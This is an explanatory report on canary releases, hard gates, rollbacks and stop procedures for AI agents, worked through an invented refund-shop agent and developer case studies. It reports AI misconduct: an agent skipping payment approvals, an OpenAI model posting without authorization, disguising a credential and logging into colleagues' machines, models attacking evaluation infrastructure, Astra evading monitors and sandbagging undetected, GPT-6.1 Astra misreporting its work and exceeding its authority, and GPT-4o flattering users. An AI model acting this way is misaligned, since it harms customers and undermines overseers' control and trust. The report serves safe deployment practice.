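*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's internal state from the changes it has made in the world, which can't be undone in the same way. Database engineers handle such changes with a *saga*, which splits a long job into small steps and pairs each with a compensating action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this to agents by sorting their actions into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable. An agent needs explicit permission before taking a non-compensable action.

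For the refund agent, a wrong note on an order is compensable, an overpayment is partly compensable, and disclosing an address is non-compensable.

Even when compensation is possible, it may be wrong. The candidate paid for the lamp without approval, but the lamp was broken, and a member of staff might have approved the $80. Automatically reclaiming the money would harm the customer over an internal violation. Other agents may also have acted in the meantime. Suppose the candidate overpaid by $30, and the incumbent corrected this while handling a second request by deducting $30 from the next refund. If the shop then reclaimed the overpayment, the customer would lose the $30 twice.

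A compensating action needs the same controls as the original. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats it as a separate operation that requires its own authorization. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes an earlier system for using a language model to choose each compensating action and its inputs, because the model can invent them. The shop can list the compensating actions beforehand and have staff choose which to use. Each compensating action also needs an idempotency key, or a retry could reclaim the same $30 twice.

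### When the incumbent fails the same gate

The admission rule assumes that the incumbent can safely take requests, which may be false. In the refund trace, a network fault crashed the permission check, which the incumbent also uses, so the incumbent may have paid refunds without approval in the same minute. A tool like CAS wouldn't reveal this because it only compares the two versions, so the shop has to run every hard gate on both.

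If the incumbent fails too, the shop has to reduce what the incumbent can do. The payment service could lower its limit to $50 for both agents, leaving larger refunds to staff. That would affect 1,000 of the 20,000 daily tasks. Staff already approve those refunds, so their extra work would mostly be making the payments.

The shop could also return to an older version that passed the gate, but this helps only if the fault is in the agent. An older version would use the same broken permission check. The shop should plan these fallbacks before the canary begins, so that staff don't have to work out at 10:09 how to run a refund service without an agent.

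### Graded responses

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes milder responses as well as a full stop. Its system monitors new versions of a robot's skills, such as grasping an object, then either continues, restricts the new version, escalates the decision or rolls back. It can remove the new version, demote it to testing, or limit it to lower-risk environments. The refund shop could likewise restrict a slow candidate to small refunds. Hard gates shouldn't have this range of responses, because a violation already means the candidate has failed.

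The system ran on a simulated robot arm, and the researchers deliberately made some upgrades faulty. When every upgrade took effect immediately, the rate of unsafe activations in the final round averaged 60%. With the full process of checks, testing and monitoring, it was zero. Task success was 67.4% with the full process and 72.9% with immediate upgrades, a difference that could be due to chance.

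Rollback worked less reliably, restoring a safe, working state in 79.6% of attempts after the researchers disturbed the robot's sensors, movements or surroundings. That failure rate of about one in five is a strong reason to stop admissions and freeze writes before attempting a rollback. Checking beforehand whether a rollback would work seems to help. Qin and colleagues estimate that the success rate would have been 58.3% without this check, although they calculated this from recorded runs rather than by repeating the experiment.

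### ICAN-Deploy and rollback after a crash

A related system, ICAN-Deploy, keeps a certified robot's *hash* unchanged when a skill's version changes. A hash is a digital fingerprint that changes whenever its input changes, and a robot's certificate may refer to one. If the hash covered the version of every skill, each canary would change it, and the robot might need a new certificate. *ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the hash from the skills' names, the prompt, the policies and a few other settings, but leaves out the skills' version numbers. For example, replacing version 1.0.0 of "grasp" with 1.1.0 leaves the hash unchanged.

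During a canary, the system keeps the new version number in a separate, provisional list. If the canary passes, a single locked step copies the number to the active list. If it fails, or the program reports an error, the system clears the provisional entry and the old version remains active. This pattern also suits the refund shop, because rollback doesn't have to reconstruct the old version's settings.

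The researchers ran 100 canary cycles on a simulated robot arm, and the hash never changed. A comparison version that included version numbers produced three different hashes in each cycle. The hash is designed to stay constant by leaving out everything that changes, so this result confirms that the program follows its design. The researchers also caused 50 errors in the program that supplies the canary's measurements. The system rolled back all 50 times, but without the code that handles such errors, the new version remained active every time.

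These were errors inside a program that kept running and could clean up after itself. The test doesn't show what happens if the power fails or the whole process suddenly ends. ICAN-Deploy keeps the state of each canary in memory, so a restart loses it, which would be unacceptable for a stop flag. By default it also promotes a canary that received no traffic, which the shop's rules would treat as missing evidence.

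Qin and colleagues also point out that behaviour can change while the hash stays the same. For example, a later version of "grasp" could use much more force. The hash therefore can't replace a log of exact versions. The scheme also wouldn't cover many of the refund agent's updates, because changing the prompt changes the hash.

### Automatic stops and human confirmation

Some commercial products leave the decision to a person. In MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the software flags suspicious behaviour, and a staff member reviews it and confirms a quarantine. The quarantine blocks the agent's access to its language models through MuleSoft's gateway. This should prevent the agent from choosing new steps, but a payment request it has already sent could still go through. Staff can reverse the quarantine, and the product logs both the quarantine and any reversal.

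Waiting for a person to confirm a stop can take much longer than carrying it out. Help Net Security's *LaunchDarkly adds real-time controls for AI agents in production* reports the vendor's claim that its product can deliver a settings change in under 200 milliseconds. But if the alarm comes at 1 a.m. and the reviewer arrives at 8, the refund shop would admit about 290 more tasks in those seven hours unless the cap stopped it first. MuleSoft's product also waits an hour by default before repeating an alert for the same agent, problem and verdict, so a reviewer who misses the first alert may not get another for an hour.

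Human confirmation is more reasonable when no other agent can take over, because a false alarm then interrupts the service. It is also more reasonable when the detector raises many false alarms. MuleSoft's detector may do so, because users can define a problem in a written prompt, which suggests that a language model does at least some of the judging. With a canary that has a deterministic hard gate, the incumbent can take the next request, and an unapproved payment can be identified from the records. The shop should therefore automatically stop sending new tasks to the canary and require human confirmation only to reset the stop.

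### A stop drill

The parts of a stop may each pass their own test and still fail together. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that carry out changes. The shop therefore needs to test its own stop, using a candidate with a deliberate fault.

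For the drill, engineers modify a copy of the agent to skip approval for refunds above $50. They turn off the permission check for this copy so the payments go through. The copy receives only planted tasks, which pass through the real routers, payment service and monitor, and it cannot access real customers' orders. Before the first violation, it has 14 tasks running, including one with a delayed payment, one with a child agent and one with a scheduled refund.

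The engineers then measure how long each part of the response takes. The targets below are examples.

| Interval | Target | Source of the times |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved payment to alarm | 1 minute | Payment service and monitor |
| Alarm to the last admission by any router | 5 seconds, or 2 minutes for a router that has lost contact | Router logs |
| Alarm to the last write by a running task | 10 seconds | Payment and message systems |
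| Alarm to a response from someone with authority | 15 minutes | On-call log |
| Alarm to a decision on every running task | 30 minutes | Task records |
| Start of rollback to confirmed return of the incumbent's settings | 5 minutes | Settings database |

The times should come from the systems that carry out the actions. The controller may record that it stopped payments at 10:09:05, but engineers need the payment service's records to confirm that none went out at 10:09:20. They also count the tasks admitted after the alarm, the duplicate payments and the scheduled jobs that still ran. In a successful drill, the last two counts are zero.

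Later drills should break the stopping system itself. Engineers can disconnect one router, shut down the monitor, or cut power to the controller just after the alarm, then check that admissions are still stopped when the controller restarts. They can also delay a payment by 90 seconds while its task moves to the incumbent. At least one drill should take place at night, when the person with authority is asleep.

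One successful drill is weak evidence that the stop works. By the same calculation as for clean canaries, ten successes in a row are still compatible with a stop that fails 26% of the time. After 100, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to about 3%. Drills that need staff will always be few, but the shop can run the automatic part every night and after any change to the routers, the monitor or the payment service.

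## When may a release expand, or return after a stop?

Each stage of a canary ends in one of three decisions. If the candidate has met every requirement, the shop expands the release. If it has broken a hard gate or is clearly worse than the shop allows, the shop rejects it. If the evidence supports neither decision, the shop keeps the candidate at its current traffic and permissions.

A hold is easy to misuse. In one stage of the shop's rollout, the candidate is allowed to resolve at most 2 percentage points fewer requests than the incumbent (all figures for the shop are illustrative). After 3,000 tasks it resolves 1.3 points fewer, but the data are compatible with a gap of up to 2.2. If the gap stays the same, another 3,000 tasks will narrow the range enough to expand. The shop should collect them only if its plan already allowed for one extension, because extending until the result looks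 good causes false results, as any repeated testing does. The extra tasks also need their own exposure allowance, and the hold needs a deadline so that the candidate does not stay in use indefinitely without approval.

*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) gives a rule for combining verdicts from three layers of tests. A release goes ahead if all three layers pass, is blocked if any layer returns a rollback verdict, and otherwise goes to a person. A layer returns a rollback verdict only if its pass rate is below 60%, so one failed approval check out of ten would put the release on hold, whereas a hard gate would reject it.

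### Why elapsed time is not enough

Commey suggests giving a changed prompt 5–10% of traffic and monitoring it for 24 to 48 hours. In the refund shop, that would cover 1,000 to 4,000 tasks. Under the same rule, a shop with 200 requests a day would cover only 10 to 40, and 10 clean tasks are compatible with a violation rate of 26%.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes an alternative called confidence bootstrapping. It uses failure-free driving so far, excluding time spent parked, to support a cautious prediction about a limited period ahead. That prediction determines how far the deployment may go next.

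Each stage needs both a minimum number of tasks and a minimum period, and exceeding one doesn't make up for falling short on the other. The minimum period is needed because a five-hour canary can miss nights and weekends, and a customer may take a week to complain.

### More traffic or more authority

More traffic exposes more customers to errors the candidate could already make, while a new permission makes new errors possible. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of agents that help run online services, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that authority should rise only with evidence gathered at the same level of authority. Their ladder of tests runs from recorded data through replays, sandboxes and shadow mode to a live canary, and they hold that a claim can't go beyond the highest rung tested. Of the 22 systems they audited, 14 only advised people, six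 could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes.

The survey lists six questions to answer before an agent gets more authority:

- Which records support each of its claims?
- Which tools can it call?
- Which of those calls change something?
- How does it express uncertainty or decline to answer?
- What confirms that a fix worked, and what triggers a rollback?
- Which rung of the ladder supports the authority requested?

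The last question is the hardest for the refund agent. Even 3,000 clean recommendations wouldn't justify letting it make payments.

### A four-stage schedule

This schedule is an illustration for the invented shop, not an industry standard.

| Stage | Cap | Permissions | Evidence needed to move on | Who approves the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow run | 3,000 copied requests, no live exposure | Simulated tools | No attempt to break a hard gate | Head of the release team |
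| 2. Recommendations | 200 live tasks over 2 days | Read the task's order and recommend a decision; staff reply and pay | No violation; staff agree with at least 95% of recommendations | Head of refunds |
| 3. Payments | 200 live tasks over 7 days, half of them above $50; $20,000 | Also send messages and request refunds up to $100, with approval above $50 | No violation during the tasks or the next 7 days | Head of refunds and finance director |
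| 4. More traffic | 3,000 live tasks over 3 days; $75,000 | Same as stage 3 | No violation during the tasks or the next 7 days; at most 2 points fewer requests resolved than the incumbent | Risk officer outside the release team |

From stage 2 to stage 3, the number of tasks stays the same but the candidate's authority rises. Changing a candidate's permissions makes it a new candidate, so the count restarts from zero in stage 3.

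Stage 4 differs from stage 3 only in having more traffic, so the shop can combine results from both stages for the same kind of task. Stage 3 contains 100 refunds above $50 and stage 4 about 150. If the candidate gets approval for all 250, the upper bound on its rate of skipped approvals is 1.2%, or about 12 a day at full release. That bound is too high to rely on the candidate alone, so the permission check has to stay after the release.

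The fourth stage also needs a larger loss budget. Even a perfect candidate would pay out about $60,000, at an average of $20 per task. The finance director therefore has to accept a possible loss of $75,000 before the stage begins.

The whole schedule takes almost four weeks, which is a long time for a small change such as a better greeting. Lonkar suggests sorting changes into risk tiers that determine the size and length of the canary and who must approve it. A change of wording might be low risk, a change to memory retrieval medium, and a new financial permission high. The team has to choose the tier before it sees any results, or it could relabel a candidate as low risk once the evidence began to look thin. Even prompt edits need care, since Commey's general-purpose rules also looked harmless.

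### From a stopped release to a new candidate

Say the unapproved $80 refund for the lamp was the candidate's 120th task in stage 3, and the investigation confirms that the alarm was true. The release then goes through five steps:

1. Staff look for every fault that contributed. They find two. The permission check lets calls through when it crashes, and a new line in the prompt tells the candidate to settle requests quickly, which led it to skip approval.
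2. Engineers make the check refuse calls when it crashes, and remove the line from the prompt. If they fixed only the check, the agent would still try to skip approval and only one barrier would stand in its way.
3. The repaired agent gets a new version number. The same goes for repairs that seem purely technical. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) requires a full set of release stages even for new serving software or hardware.
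4. The team repeats all the offline checks.
5. The new candidate enters the schedule at stage 1, with its task count at zero.

The offline checks begin with the lamp request, and one clean rerun isn't enough. If the old version skipped approval on that request one time in ten, it would pass a single rerun 90% of the time without any repair. It takes 29 consecutive clean reruns to show with 95% confidence that the rate of skipped approvals on this request is below 10%.

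Then the team checks whether the repair broke anything else. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026), a method for improving agents one release candidate at a time, compares versions case by case. A case that used to pass and now fails is a regression, even if the total improves. For example, a repair that fixes 12 cases and breaks 5 would raise the total by 7 but still cause 5 regressions.

Zhang tests every candidate on the same development cases and keeps a separate set for one final evaluation. Lonkar is stricter and requires a new sample once test results have influenced a repair, because the old cases are no longer fresh evidence about the repaired version. The shop should add the lamp request to its permanent tests to detect the return of known faults, and also use new cases to look for faults that nobody has seen yet.

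### What a repaired candidate can inherit

The 119 clean tasks tested a version that still had the line about speed, so the release team can't just keep them and discard the 120th. Without that line, the candidate might seek approval properly, or it might start asking for approval on the wrong order.

Evidence gathered before a change in conditions can still support a safety claim afterward. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how far failure-free driving in one set of conditions supports a safety claim about another. In its example, 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones. After 200 new scenarios, adding the 1,000 old ones raises confidence in the claim from 84.4% to about 89.9%.

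That calculation starts from 80% confidence and assumes that the new conditions are probably no worse, since adverse situations make up 9% of them instead of 14%. It also deals with a change in driving conditions rather than in software. Related work on changed vehicle software, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* summarizes, also relies on assumptions of improvement. The shop has little basis for assuming improvement, because the new canary is meant to test whether the repair made the candidate better.

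The shop can still reuse evidence about anything the repair didn't touch. This includes tests of the payment service's $100 limit, the results of stop drills, the detectors' error rates and the incumbent's record.

### Who may reset a false alarm?

An unchanged candidate can resume its canary after a false alarm, once someone has decided that the alarm was false. The release team shouldn't make that decision, because it wants the release to go ahead. The shop should name a person outside the team, with a deputy for nights and holidays, and deny both the release team and the candidate access to the reset command. Lonkar similarly separates proposing a change, measuring it and deciding which risks are acceptable, and wants the logs to show who did each.

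This authority covers only false alarms. Even if staff would have approved the lamp refund, no one may reset that stop and let the same version continue.

Lonkar's canary record contains fingerprints of both versions, the start and end times, the amount of exposure, the measurements, the alarms, the reason for any rollback and any compensating actions. For a reset, the shop should add:

- who reset the stop, and when
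- the evidence that the alarm was false
- what changed in the detector, and whether it still catches known violations
- how many tasks and how much money the canary had used

The canary keeps its old count. After a false alarm at task 120, the candidate has 80 tasks left, not a new 200.

### How repeated attempts defeat a gate

A gate that rarely passes a bad candidate can still let one through when it tests many. If each bad candidate has a 5% chance of wrongly passing, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% for ten bad candidates and 64% for 20.

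Repaired versions of the same agent share many faults, so their test results are unlikely to be independent. Even so, if each faulty version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is at most 50%. But a team that studies each rejection may learn how to satisfy the test without fixing the fault, which would raise each version's chance of passing above 5%.

Losses can also add up across attempts. Ten canaries, each with a $20,000 cap, put a total of $200,000 at risk, so whoever authorizes a new canary should see the total exposure of all earlier attempts.

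Lonkar's Evidence-Governed Evolution addresses the statistical problem with a single error budget, α, for all candidates. The *j*th candidate may use at most this share of it:

6α ÷ (π² × j²)

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to π²/6, so the shares never total more than α, however many candidates follow. Each share is split among the statistical tests and, within each test, between measuring the improvement and measuring the bias of the scoring method. The table shows the result for a 5% budget and three tests, when the candidate's true result exceeds each threshold by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

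| Candidate | Share of the error budget | Observations needed for each test |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.04% | 84,564 |
| 10th | 0.03% | 158,247 |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 231,929 |

The count of candidates never restarts, even after a rejection or a rollback. If a team could count every candidate as its first, each would be allowed a 3.04% chance of being wrongly accepted, and the chance of wrongly accepting at least one of ten independent bad candidates could reach 27%.

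The required sample grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the error share, but a 5% canary would still need about 23 weeks to collect the observations required for the tenth candidate, compared with 12 for the first.

Lonkar's guarantee covers only the offline tests, but the shop could apply the same shares to its clean live tasks in the canary. It would then need about 233 clean tasks from the first candidate and 540 from the tenth, instead of 200, to bound the violation rate at 1.5%. At $100 per task, the shop could lose $54,000 on 540 tasks, well above the $20,000 budget for stage 3.

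This sets a stricter test for later candidates, even though the tenth may be the best. If the shop commits in advance to at most ten candidates, it can give each one 0.5%, which requires about 354 clean tasks per candidate. It could also submit fewer candidates, which takes less testing. Zhang counts repeated rejection as a reason to stop iterating, and a team whose first four repairs have failed probably needs a better diagnosis more than it needs a fifth canary.

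### Gradual decline over many releases

An agent can get steadily worse even if every release passes its test. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They simulated updates to a diagnostic program and measured the share of sick patients it detected and the share of healthy patients it cleared. An update was acceptable if it improved one share and lowered the other by less than 5 percentage points.

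In one simulation, each update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between them, so both fell by 1.25 points every two updates. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version allowed this to continue, and both measures ended well below where they started. Policies that required each update to be acceptable against all earlier approved versions, under an error budget, limited the decline.

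Lonkar's fixed reference version also limits decline, and testing a replacement for it uses the same error budget as testing candidates. With a tolerance of 1 point and three replacements that may each lose half a point, the total permitted decline is 1 + (3 × 0.5) = 2.5 points. This total holds only if the measure and the mix of tasks stay the same.

A fixed reference protects the original level of performance but not later gains. If the reference resolves 85% of requests and the incumbent has reached 93%, a candidate that falls back to 84% still passes with a 1-point tolerance, as long as it improves some other primary objective. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, where updates alternately improved and worsened, comparing only with the original version gave the worst results, little better than approving everything. Comparing with the last approved version gave the best average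 performance in that simulation because its tests were less strict. The shop should therefore replace its reference after a substantial gain.

Tests can also use up an error budget. In the approach of Feng and colleagues, a test's share returns to the budget after a set period (15 time steps in the simulations). A shorter period makes approval easier but allows more mistakes over the years. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that this kind of error control assumes that the data follow the same pattern throughout, which would not hold during a holiday season.

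### Promotion that the shop can withdraw

Approval at the end of stage 4 shouldn't be permanent. Zhao and colleagues say the operator should revoke it when the evidence, the agent's interfaces or its operating conditions change materially. If unsupported actions become more common, or the monitoring no longer covers the same events, the agent should go back to shadow mode until replays and a canary have re-established the evidence. This recommendation comes from a literature review, which found no controlled evidence of production outcomes for either of the two systems that could make changes.

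The case for it depends on what the original evidence covered. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes between changes to the service, changes in how people use it and changes in how assessors measure it, because each can invalidate a different part of an assessment. For the refund agent, a silent model update by the provider would undermine the evidence about the candidate. Opening in a new country would leave that evidence valid for existing customers but not for the new ones. If the shop found that its approval log had been dropping entries since March, it could no longer trust the clean result.

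To withdraw a promotion, the shop needs another agent or enough staff to take over 20,000 tasks a day. The obvious replacement is the old incumbent, which may stop working as tools and data formats change. Lonkar recommends a tested recovery package that includes the earlier configuration, the matching tool versions, the routing settings and any steps for converting stored memory. The shop should also keep testing the old version against the current hard gates, because an agent that was safe in spring may not follow a refund rule introduced in summer.

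## How have AI developers limited and stopped releases?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several releases that they limited, withdrew or cancelled, but few were canaries. Some involved restricted access, in which the developer chooses who may use a model, usually because of concerns about misuse, and may never compare versions. Others were pre-release tests, which happen before any customer uses the model, or pauses in training, which may happen months before release. The table groups the main cases by type.

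| Case | Kind | Who was exposed | Warning signal | Time to stop | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Rollback after full release | ChatGPT users | User feedback and internal signals | 3 days to a partial fix, 5 to a full rollback | Staff |
| Three Claude Code changes, March–April 2026 | Reversal after release | Different groups of users | Complaints, then wider tests | 4 to 34 days | Staff |
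| Long-running OpenAI model, by July 2026 | Limited internal trial | OpenAI employees | Unwanted actions | Not published | Staff |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Suspension after full release | All users | Government order | 3 days after launch | Anthropic, to comply with the order |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Restricted access | Selected organizations, then subscribers | None reported | No stop reported | A monitor stops single tasks |
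| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Pre-release test | No customers | Acting without permission, false reports | Before release | Staff |
| OpenAI research model, September 20, 2026 | Stopped training run | No customers | Monitor alert | About 2.5 hours | OpenAI |

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a chat model used in ChatGPT, and restored the previous version. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. GPT-4o was not an agent, but the update went through most of the stages that an agent release would.

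OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked a model update with offline tests, safety checks, hands-on trials by expert staff and an A/B test with a small number of users. The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

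The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also added those ratings as a new reward in the update's training, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Flattery could therefore raise the model's score in both training and the test, so a larger test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. They changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began the rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying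 that the rollback had finished for free users but not yet for paid users. The article reports 500 million active users.

Google's rule of thumb, which starts at 0.1% and expands tenfold each day, would also have reached full release on Sunday, the day the problem became clear. It would have exposed far fewer people on Thursday and Friday, but they would also have made fewer complaints. Each stage has to last longer than a day to catch a fault that people notice only after several conversations.

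OpenAI announced no conditions for bringing the update back, but it changed its rules for later launches. It had used tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and it said such problems could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment checks and planned an optional trial phase for some releases.

Quieter faults can take longer to find, as with the three Claude Code changes, which Anthropic took between 4 and 34 days to reverse.

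### Canary releases at Microsoft

Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 people from 12 Microsoft product teams that were building language models into their software, and found that every team used canary releases. Each new version passes through a series of audience groups, which Microsoft calls rings, before it reaches the public. One engineer called the time a version spent inside the company a "burning in" period. Another interviewee's team learned from an early ring that its new feature was full of bugs.

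These interviews are good evidence that the practice is common at Microsoft, but not that it matches the full method. The products were mostly features such as slide generation, and the interviewees had volunteered. The description of the rings gives no sizes, durations or stop thresholds. A ring limits who gets a version first, but it isn't an exposure cap unless it also limits time or tasks.

Automatic detection seems to have been less common than staged release. In a survey that accompanied the interviews, 36.4% of respondents had tried systems that automatically raise an alert when something goes wrong. This evidence is weak because fewer than 3% of the people who received the survey answered it, and the respondents weren't the same group as the interviewees.

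Microsoft's teams also had trouble finding a signal to monitor. Few users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so some teams counted how often the model apologized. Privacy rules prevented engineers from reading what commercial customers typed or what the model answered. Engineers therefore often couldn't resolve a doubtful alarm by reading the task, as the refund shop's staff can. Customers in an early-access program, who had signed confidentiality agreements, partly filled this gap by telling the team which scenarios had failed.

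### A paused trial inside OpenAI

The public case closest to an agent canary is OpenAI's internal trial of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Employees used the model on real work, with monitoring and limited access. OpenAI paused access after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests hadn't revealed, including the unauthorized GitHub post and the disguised credential described earlier.

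Before restoring it, the company made several changes:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, having found that its models got worse at this during long sessions.
- It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions.
- It gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing and let them intervene more easily.

OpenAI restored limited access after the new monitor did better in the replay of past incidents. It reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

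This resembles the return procedure for the refund agent. However, OpenAI didn't publish how many employees were involved, how long the trial lasted, how much time passed between the first unwanted action and the pause, or what results the model had to achieve before it could return. It also cautions that the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, so a replay without an incident doesn't show that the safeguards would have stopped one.

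OpenAI has described some of the low-severity cases the monitor missed. In one, without a good reason, the model logged in to other machines under its user's account and tried to log in to some that belonged to colleagues. In another, it ran a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on the machine, but the command timed out. A stricter gate could count both cases as violations, including the second, which did no damage only because the command failed.

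The GitHub post also shows that a rollback can undo little of what an agent has already done. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of those entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the benchmark.

### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-6 Astra because people might misuse it, or it might cause harm on its own initiative. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It is the first model to reach the company's threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity capability.

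OpenAI therefore planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced security work and later extend it to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. The general release was much less restricted. The news site The Stack reported that it began with a "limited set of organizations" and that all paying subscribers were due to follow within days. The arrangement limits exposure mainly through permissions. Neither account mentions any results that the first group had to produce before the second got access, and a group that OpenAI chose for expertise or trustworthiness wouldn't be a representative sample anyway.

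Most of the published comparison between Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from tests before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that could block the model even from internal use, and a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent. In the simulation, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. The simulation resembles a shadow run with Sol as the control, but the overview gives only the ratio and not the number of flags, so the absolute size of the reduction is unknown.

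OpenAI also built tests based on a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The tests gave agents very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Sol's production safeguards were switched off, so the 56% doesn't measure how often it would do this in normal use.

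#### Automatic stops for single tasks

Astra's release includes an automatic stop. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools for an outside customer, and halt activity that may be unauthorized. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may then have to review the action before the model continues. If a customer's own software called the model directly, the task ends.

This stop affects one task at a time. If the monitor halted 500 tasks in an hour, other customers could still start new ones, unless OpenAI had another rule to prevent that, like the refund shop's limit on blocked attempts. OpenAI's posts on Astra don't describe such a rule.

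The stop also depends on a monitor that Astra may be better than Sol at evading. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests undetected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that this made Astra more likely to break rules in ordinary use, and its other tests suggested the opposite. Still, fewer alarms can result from either better behaviour or weaker detection. A team can distinguish between them by giving both versions the same planted violations and measuring how many the monitor catches from each.

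### GPT-6.1 Astra failed before release

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but cancelled the launch after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes used external tools when it was unsafe to do so.

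GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, a soft metric, but worse on authorization, and OpenAI didn't accept the trade. The decision is consistent with a hard gate, but it's unclear whether it was one in the strict sense, because Jain didn't give a threshold or say whether OpenAI had set it beforehand. She described safety work as involving trade-offs, which could also mean that the company weighed the results as a whole.

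The failure was found before any customer used the model, so this was a successful pre-release test rather than a stopped canary. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model, but it mentions no conditions for a later release. All three articles rely on the same Wall Street Journal report, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

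### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and suspended it three days later because of a government order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the United States had placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected partners. The controls took effect immediately and barred access by foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

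The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. In its own assessment, Anthropic argues that the danger was small because less capable models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same code. The suspension wasn't triggered by a monitor, a comparison with an older version or a threshold Anthropic set in advance.

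The case shows that a narrow stop in a canary requires a way to identify the tasks it should cover. If the refund shop had to stop serving customers in one country but its router couldn't identify where requests came from, the shop would have to stop serving everyone.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirms that access was restored. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. By the company's own count, it blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during routine programming. Anthropic worked on the classifier with the government but doesn't say that it was a formal condition for lifting the controls. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, much as the refund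 shop's router falls back on the incumbent.

After the return, some subscribers could use Fable 5 for up to 50% of their weekly allowance until July 7. This limited only how each subscriber could use their allowance. It didn't limit how many people used the model or what it could do, so it wasn't an exposure cap.

Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common way to rate methods that bypass safeguards. The rating depends on how much a method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the method. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. This response is set in advance, but it begins only after a human judgment, and the resulting repair may not involve a stop.

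### Stopping times in training and testing

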